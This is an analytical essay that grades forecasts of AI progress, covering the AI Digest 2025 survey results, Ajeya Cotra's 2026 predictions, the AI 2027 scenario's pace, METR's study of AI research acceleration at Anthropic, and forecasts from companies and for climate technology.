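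In LEAP's survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released both models.

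## One survey for 2025 that erred in both directions

People tend to look up old forecasts after something surprising has happened, so a collection of them makes forecasters look worse than they are. The AI Digest survey for 2025 avoids this bias because its organisers chose the questions at the end of 2024, before anyone knew the answers, and later graded every question they could still settle.

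### Who answered

Epoch AI reports that 73% of the 421 respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Among all respondents, 90% expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. A few respondents were well-known forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, and Peter Wildeford, who finished 14th.

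Few groups anywhere expected faster progress. Where even these respondents guessed too low, most other people would probably have been further off.

### Forecasts and results

The table shows the seven questions with numerical answers. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question | Value given or known during the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
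|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
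| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The AI Futures Project's summary was that respondents were about right on benchmarks, which is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but generous for the other three. The OSWorld forecast looked better at first because Epoch AI graded it against a score of 66.3%. Correcting that score to 72.6% doubled the error to nearly 13 points.

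The share of the gap closed shows the errors more clearly than the raw scores do.

| Test | Starting score | Share of the gap closed, forecast | Share of the gap closed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 58% | 33% |
| Cybench | 35% | 42% | 72% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 47% | 64% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 21% | 22% |

Two of these starting scores are debatable, but using the alternatives changes the size of both errors and not their direction. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) excludes o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench and puts the best single-attempt score at the end of December 2024 at 62%. From 62%, respondents expected models to close 68% of the gap, and models closed 50%. On Cybench, starting from the 45% score that the organisers had missed, respondents expected models to close 31% of the gap, and models closed 67%.

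### Why the programming forecast was too high

Some respondents thought that programming problems particularly suited reasoning models. Others pointed out that AI companies cared about this test, since Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a model, and that some companies employed people to raise their scores on it. A third argument was that benchmark scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb, until only faulty questions remain. Respondents who followed this reasoning gave forecasts close to 90%. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about the same test.

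Epoch AI considers all these arguments sound and is puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%. Faulty questions probably don't explain this, because they make up only about 5% to 10% of the test. The models Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median respondent expected a single model to solve slightly more than all of them had collectively.

The forecast would have been even higher if everyone had seen the latest scores. AI Digest updated the reference figures in its survey several weeks after opening it, and some people reasoned from the old record of 55%.

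### Why the hacking forecast was too low

Cybench has only 40 tasks, so an error of 20 points is about eight tasks. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of them, and it solved 32. If it had solved 24, the median forecast would have been almost exactly right.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Many said the tasks were hard, without extending the test's past trend or saying how they got from "hard" to a number. Some also expected companies to keep high scores quiet. By spring 2025, within a few months of the survey, scores on OpenAI's own set of professional hacking tasks had risen from 23% for o1 to 58% for o3 and 70% for Deep Research, a research agent, according to AI Digest.

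Respondents disagreed about OSWorld for a different reason. Those with high forecasts thought companies could solve most of the remaining problems with ordinary engineering, while those with low forecasts thought the tasks depended on interpreting images of a screen, which language models did badly. It later became widely known that a model can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. Scores from the start and end of the year are also not strictly comparable, because OSWorld's maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and about 10% of the tasks use live websites.

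### The two forecasts that were nearly right

The median forecast for FrontierMath was within a percentage point of the result, but this was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 three weeks after the survey opened, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it. The earlier group's median was about 30 points too low and the later group's was about 10 points too high, so the overall median fell between them. If AI Digest had closed the survey on December 19, before the announcement, the median would have been far too low.

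The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the results also put too much weight on o3. In May 2025 the researcher expected the best score to clearly exceed 50%, and thought even 75% was reasonable, because only a quarter of the problems are at research level. But models failed many problems in the easier tiers, and sometimes guessed the answer to a hard problem using an informal argument. The jump from 2% to 24% may also have been smaller than it seemed. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, and o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's own tests.

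On each RE-Bench task, the starting code scores 0 and a strong solution by human experts scores 1. The 1.13 result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, which would mean the forecast of 1.1 was too low. A few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest Epoch AI considers possible.

### How wide a range respondents allowed

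Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about a third of them did. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of those ranges should contain the result.

| Question | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
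| Revenue | 58% |

The average is 77%, so respondents allowed for about the right amount of uncertainty overall. Seven questions are too few to be sure, because one surprising result makes many respondents wrong at once. The OSWorld figure may also date from before Epoch AI corrected the score. These forecasters did much better than those in Steinhardt's contests, where the results fell far into the upper tail, but their task was easier because they were looking only a year ahead. Revenue was the only question on which a large share of them had ruled out what happened.

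### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's original safety framework rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. AI Digest asked for the probability that the rating in each area would rise during 2025.

| Area | Change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |
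| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |

OpenAI rated o3-mini medium for autonomy less than two weeks after the survey closed, and soon rated Deep Research medium for cybersecurity. Respondents had expected both ratings to rise, probably because they expected models to get much better at programming and using computers.

The respondents' biggest error was on weapons. A model could earn the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving much better help to someone with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Respondents gave too little weight to the second condition, which was enough on its own. Many argued that models would not devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI agrees that they have not.

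If the three settled questions were independent, the median probabilities would imply about a 12% chance that all three ratings would rise (0.65 × 0.60 × 0.30). This is mild evidence of underprediction, and the questions were not independent, because one company set all the ratings. OpenAI's ratings later rose much further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rates the model it describes as critical for cybersecurity under the framework that replaced the original one.

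### Where the revenue error came from

The three companies' combined revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Three explanations are worth separating.

First, the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated. It consisted of $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, $1 billion that Anthropic was projected to reach by the end of the year, and $0.1 billion for xAI. Epoch AI later estimated that by the end of December OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion.

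The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the outdated figure. If respondents had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion error, assuming that respondents multiplied it by a growth rate they had chosen.

A second possibility is that people misread the question and forecast revenue for all of 2025, which would be much lower than twelve times December's. Cotra did misread it this way. Grading her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she notes that total revenue for 2025 was very close to her forecast of $17 billion. But she concluded that the mistake had not affected her number, because she had multiplied the survey's annualized figure by a growth rate. Eli Lifland, who led the survey's grading, makes the same argument about respondents in general. Of the 33 people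 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, and the other 22 were unclear.

The largest part of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Perfect data and careful reading would not have removed this part of the error.

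Respondents may also have relied on OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which the survey included with a note that it implied a higher annualized figure by December. Adding a few billion dollars for Anthropic and xAI would have brought the total close to $16 billion.

### Public concern

Gallup, a polling company, asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. Respondents to the forecasting survey expected the share naming computers or advancing technology to more than quadruple in 2025, to about 2%, but it rose by only about half, to roughly 0.6%.

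Respondents overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. Some of those with the highest forecasts, above 5%, expected job losses and worries about AI safety to cause a sudden rise in concern. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents gave the question little thought and picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

### No single correction would have worked

Cotra's forecasts were somewhat too high for almost every benchmark and much too low for revenue. She pointed out that the usual view is the reverse, that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. The survey's median forecast doesn't fit the usual view either, because it was too low for both hacking tests and revenue.

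AI Digest found that people who forecast high on one question tended to do so on the others. Someone who forecast slightly higher on every question would have done better on revenue, Cybench and OSWorld but worse on SWE-bench and public concern. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

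Staff of the AI Futures Project, who expect faster progress than most, placed 10th, 16th and 41st. They did well on Cybench, where faster progress was the right answer, and on public concern, where it was not. Their worst results were on SWE-bench and RE-Bench, where they forecast too much progress. They seem to have done well because they judged each question separately.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25. They asked about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, as in 2025, and added questions on how much AI helps people with their work. The questions resolve on December 31.

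One new question asks how quickly METR's time horizons are doubling. Traders on a matching Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months and only 5% to one over seven months, the doubling time from 2019 to 2025. Press reports in November put it at 3.6 months, close to the middle of the traders' range. The traders had taken the recent trend into account, unlike LEAP's experts, whose forecasts that spring implied a doubling every seven months.

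### Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index

In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts on several of the same subjects. One was for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one measure of general ability. The index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate because Epoch AI adds harder tests.

As Epoch AI explains, the index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the numbers that best fit all the known scores. A logistic curve connects them:

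expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 should score 12%, one at 160 should score 50%, and one at 170 should score 88%. Raising ability from 170 to 180 would add only ten percentage points to the score, so this benchmark would reveal little about models above 170.

The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the numbers for others. It also changed its statistical method in 2026 (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Comparisons across the year are therefore accurate only to within a few points.

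The record stood at 154 when Cotra made her forecast, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She predicted 169 for the end of 2026, almost exactly what that trend would give. The table compares the leading models with a straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the record-setting reasoning models released up to June 2026. The last two values in the trend column are projections.

| Model | Date | ECI | Trend |
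|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 154 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 | 158 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166, later 169 | 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

Lee reported GPT-6 Astra's first score, 166, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By October 23, Epoch AI listed both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, so the record had reached Cotra's forecast more than two months early. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, according to Epoch AI, which matched the top of the trend's 90% interval for that date. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, which uses a later fit, lists the record at 173 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153. On that scale, the record rose by 20 points, compared with the 15 Cotra had expected.

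If the end of the year counts as her median date for reaching 169, the wait ratio is about 0.8. That error is much smaller than the one in her time-horizon forecast, which she called far too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The two forecasts were not very consistent with each other. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A rise of 15 points would therefore mean three doublings, from 5 hours to about 40, but Cotra forecast only 24 hours.

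A single index also hides differences between subjects. When Astra first appeared, it scored 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index and 164 on the software engineering version, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Cotra calculated that a model with an ECI of 169 should score about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, then lowered this to about 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87%. That model came out in June with an ECI of only 162. Mathematical ability had moved ahead of general ability, and the score had already passed the 75% that LEAP's median expert expected by 2030. Epoch AI has revised the test since 2025, so the comparison is approximate.

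### Her forecasts about particular tasks

Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, and five that it probably would not. She was about 80% sure of each prediction, so she expected to be wrong about one task on each list. The lists pair easier and harder versions of similar work. For example, she thought AI would probably be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests but not a wedding for 100, and to make a coherent four-minute video but not a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry.

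In mathematics, Cotra correctly expected AI to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad. She did not expect AI to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish, but OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations surpassed that standard in September.

Her caution about video games has held up so far. She predicted that AI would not match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra wins 35% of games on the hardest setting, while the best human players win an estimated 95%. In six months, models had gone from struggling to finish the original game to winning more than 90% of games on its basic setting.

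Many of the other tasks will be hard to grade. Cotra did not set an exact limit on how much computing power the AI could use, and planned to rely on the judgment of well-informed friends where nobody could run a direct test.

She gave only a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research, which she defined as the point when the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff while slowing by less than a quarter. Tests at Epoch AI suggest that released models are well short of this. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get. The models did best on coding and data analysis and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test that included the two models with the highest ECI scores, neither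 of which met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Revenue in 2026

After her large error for 2025, Cotra forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December 2026, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her best guess for 2025. But $110 billion is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from, and a fivefold increase would be about $152 billion.

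OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI's revenue alone was well above the combined total of a year earlier. A $70 billion figure that circulated in September had been adjusted to match Anthropic's accounting, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

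Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method counts the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI's counts only the $80 the developer receives. The choice of method changes OpenAI's revenue figure by about $20 billion, more than respondents to the 2025 survey expected all three companies to earn.

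For the total to reach $110 billion, Anthropic and xAI would need about $60 billion between them if OpenAI's own figure counts, or $40 billion if the adjusted one does. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the annualized revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at over $2.5 billion and the company's overall growth at about tenfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would grow from $0.9 billion at the end of 2024 to $90 billion at the end of 2026, and Cotra's forecast would again be too low. If its revenue grew tenfold in 2025 but only fivefold in 2026, it would reach $45 billion, and the total could fall on either side of $110 billion, depending on which of OpenAI's figures counted.

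## Forecasts from the same years that were too fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented of the forecasts that were too fast, because its writers included many dated numbers and later graded them. It follows OpenBrain, an invented company that represents whichever American developer is in the lead.

The writers' median dates were later than 2027, by varying amounts. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The scenario's intelligence explosion is still in the future, but its numbers for 2025 can now be checked.

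### How the group reached 65%

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated a pace for each numerical prediction for 2025. If the scenario predicted that reaching some level would take six months and it actually took nine, the pace is 0.67.

Seven of these 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The group thought this gave computing power too much weight, since the main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing produces. So it averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. The headline figure of 65% depends on this choice, although all of these figures are below 100%.

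| | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming forecast was the clearest miss. The best score on the programming test was 72% when the scenario appeared. The scenario forecast that models would close 46% of the gap to a perfect score within a few months, but they closed 9%. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were also too optimistic about the same test. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, whereas the scenario had forecast two months.

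Time horizons are harder to grade because the group had published a graph with an error in it. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph. Readers saw the graph's forecast, so it is fairer to count the forecast as too fast.

The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up the development of better algorithms and training methods. According to Second Thoughts, the group itself estimated this speed-up at 17% of what it had predicted. The group said this was mostly because it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of that year was close to what it had originally assumed for the beginning. A METR trial had found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down.

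Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centres, which do not directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The *AI 2027* team points out in reply that leading companies' revenue later overtook the scenario's forecast, and revenue does depend on whether customers find AI useful.

The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace. It had expected companies to advertise agents as personal assistants that few people would use much, and expected specialised coding agents to do better. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip, but the product struggled to find regular users. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September. The grades for descriptive predictions are less reliable than the numerical ones because the group was judging whether its own loosely worded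 statements had come true. It did mark some down, including its prediction about the leader's advantage over its rivals.

In the scenario, AI takes over research between about January and December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 to 51 months, which moves the dates to late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

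### Longer timelines, then shorter ones

The group's expected dates moved later during 2025, as this grading would suggest, and then moved earlier throughout 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Coding fully automated | 2029 | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Coding fully automated | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Coding fully automated | November 2027 | January 2030 |
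| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

Coding counts as fully automated when the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The milestone of a superhuman AI researcher is more demanding: a company would have to prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave this second milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The change in November was therefore larger than it appears in the table.

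Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, set out the August forecasts. One of their methods starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2, its doubling time at five months and the speed-up needed at 20. These values give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which other evidence put anywhere from 1.04, in a METR study, to 4, in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

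The group's fuller model has had a similar weakness. METR's February 2026 research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* points out that changing one of the model's 33 parameters could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The simpler model has eight parameters and gave a date of about 2032, well after the scenario's. By August the group was relying more on the programmers' speed-up, partly for this reason.

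In August the group also graded *AI 2027* again and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This is not strictly comparable with the earlier 65%, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and some forecasts about computing power. Removing SWE-bench would by itself raise the average.

The group said its biggest predictive error was about public concern, and respondents to the AI Digest survey had made the same error. The scenario was also wrong about mid-2026, when it has the Chinese government merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a priority. The group saw no sign of this. The scenario did better on China's technical position. It put the leading Chinese models about six months behind, and Epoch AI's index suggested a lag of about four months.

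### METR's study of Anthropic

The November forecasts were mainly a response to evidence from inside one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

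The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The record score on Epoch AI's public index rose by 20 points in the year to November 2026, after rising at 15.5 points a year. Progress among released models was therefore about 1.3 times as fast as before, which is similar to METR's lower estimate.

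METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the industry adopting one good idea, which need not lead to further acceleration.

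Readers outside Anthropic have to take METR's 80% figure largely on trust, because they cannot check the strongest part of the case for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. The estimate is still more credible than a company's own, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions.

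Doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Researchers' work is only one input to better software, which also requires computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of the wider range, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten times because each new idea takes more work to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

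The study surprised people who already expected fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was speeding progress up to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, the same team, known for the best-known scenario of fast AI progress, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

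Others had come closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised, noting that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods. Most gave dates in 2027, one gave mid-2028, and their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's finding. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published five days after METR, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and had not worked out why their August model was wrong. Several of the methods also extend trends from the same company, so they are not fully independent.

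### Too fast for one year, right over two?

A forecast can be too fast for one year and roughly right over two if progress speeds up enough in the second. Suppose the scenario assumed steady progress. After nine months at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would have made 5.9 months of progress by the end of 2025. To catch up by the end of 2026, it would need to make the other 15.1 months of progress in 12, a pace of 126%. That is almost double the 2025 pace, a speedup close to METR's central estimate for Anthropic. The pace needed is actually higher, because progress in the scenario also accelerates.

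Lifland and colleagues say that the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario. At the start of the year, reality had lagged furthest behind the scenario on this same quantity. The claim can be checked roughly against another figure from the scenario, in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That number covers software alone, while METR measured progress from all sources, so the two need converting:

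software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up due to AI − 1) ÷ software's share of normal progress

Cotra's figures imply that software normally supplies between half and two thirds of progress. The table shows the results of applying this range to different estimates of the pace, if AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Part due to AI | Implied software speed-up |
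|---|---|---|
| 1.3, low end of METR's range | 1.24 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| 1.4, all developers | 1.32 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| 1.9, Anthropic's index | 1.72 | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 3, high end of METR's range | 2.6 | 3.4 to 4.2 |

AI was ahead of the scenario in autumn 2026 by the estimate from Anthropic's index, but still behind it by the estimate for all developers. Anthropic's figure is more relevant because the scenario follows the leading company, but unlike the broader estimate, it depends on data outsiders cannot see.

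The forecasts for 2025 were wrong, however fast progress is in 2026. For example, the forecast of an 85% score on SWE-bench by mid-2025 was too high. The date of the scenario's main event could still prove right, but nobody can judge that before the end of 2027.

It may be impossible to grade even then. Since August the group has forecast what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. If companies or governments slow development, a late arrival would not show that the forecast was too fast.

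### Company targets

The deadlines for some company forecasts have already passed. Elon Musk wrote on X in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had measured still failed half the time on software tasks that take a person about five hours. On Tesla's earnings call in July 2025, Musk said the company's robotaxis would probably be available to half the US population by the end of the year, but by then they were running only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Apple announced a more personal version of its assistant Siri in June 2024, then said in March 2025 that the new features would take longer than it had thought.

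These forecasts are memorable because they were wrong, so they don't show how often companies are too optimistic. Executives also use such dates to attract customers, investors and staff, and rarely give probabilities for them.

Anthropic's official forecast, which is still open, is that "powerful AI" will arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. The company gave this forecast to the US government in March 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and gives reasons to doubt the forecast. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, but the forecast covers most other fields as well.

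### Climate technology in the XPT

The XPT gives a cleaner comparison than company targets because the same people forecast both AI and climate technology in 2022, under the same rules. They expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts for 2024.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
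| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The carbon capture forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. The hydrogen forecasts were closer, but the experts still expected a price less than half the real one. Both technologies require companies to build expensive plants, so a promising design in 2022 could barely affect the totals for 2024 unless someone had already paid for construction.

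The institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the existing trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule across the resolved questions. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the extended trend.

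## What the tally shows

Many forecasts in the table below come from cases that attracted attention because AI reached a milestone early. A tally of such cases would show underprediction even if forecasters were unbiased. For example, if forecasters predicted 100 milestones, 50 might arrive before their median forecast dates and 50 after. Someone who wrote about only the 20 that arrived earliest relative to their forecasts would count 20 underpredictions out of 20. The tally therefore cannot show whether underprediction has ended.

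Choosing cases differently can reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had settled, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents and become smarter than any human. Loud predictions are usually about dramatic change happening soon, so a list of them overstates how often AI progress falls short of forecasts.

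The table covers forecasts whose direction of error is clear, including a few that have not formally resolved. It leaves out claims with no rule for settling them and yes-or-no forecasts that favoured the actual outcome. "Under" and "over" mean underprediction and overprediction. For prices, "over" means the forecaster expected lower prices than the actual ones. For probability forecasts, the error column gives the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened.

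The last column shows which of four kinds each question belongs to: automatically scored tests and proofs ("tests"), money and prices ("money"), use in workplaces or the physical world ("use"), or public opinion and institutions ("public").

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold, July 2025 | Under; about 8% and 16% | Tests |
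| Oct 2022 | XPT superforecasters | Olympiad gold in 2035 | July 2025 | Under; wait ratio 0.21 | Tests |
| Oct 2022 | XPT AI experts | Olympiad gold in 2030 | July 2025 | Under; wait ratio 0.35 | Tests |
| Oct 2022 | XPT, both groups | Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | Higher on all three | Under; 7% to 44% | Tests |
| July 2024 | Metaculus | 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026 | Dec 2024 | Under; wait ratio 0.21 | Tests |
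| Before April 2025 | Biosecurity survey | AI matches top virologists after 2030 | April 2025 | Under; wait ratio at most 0.15 | Tests |
| Dec 2024 | Cotra | Five benchmark scores | Lower on nearly all | Mostly over | Tests |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | RE-Bench 1.1 | 1.13 | Under by 0.03 | Tests |
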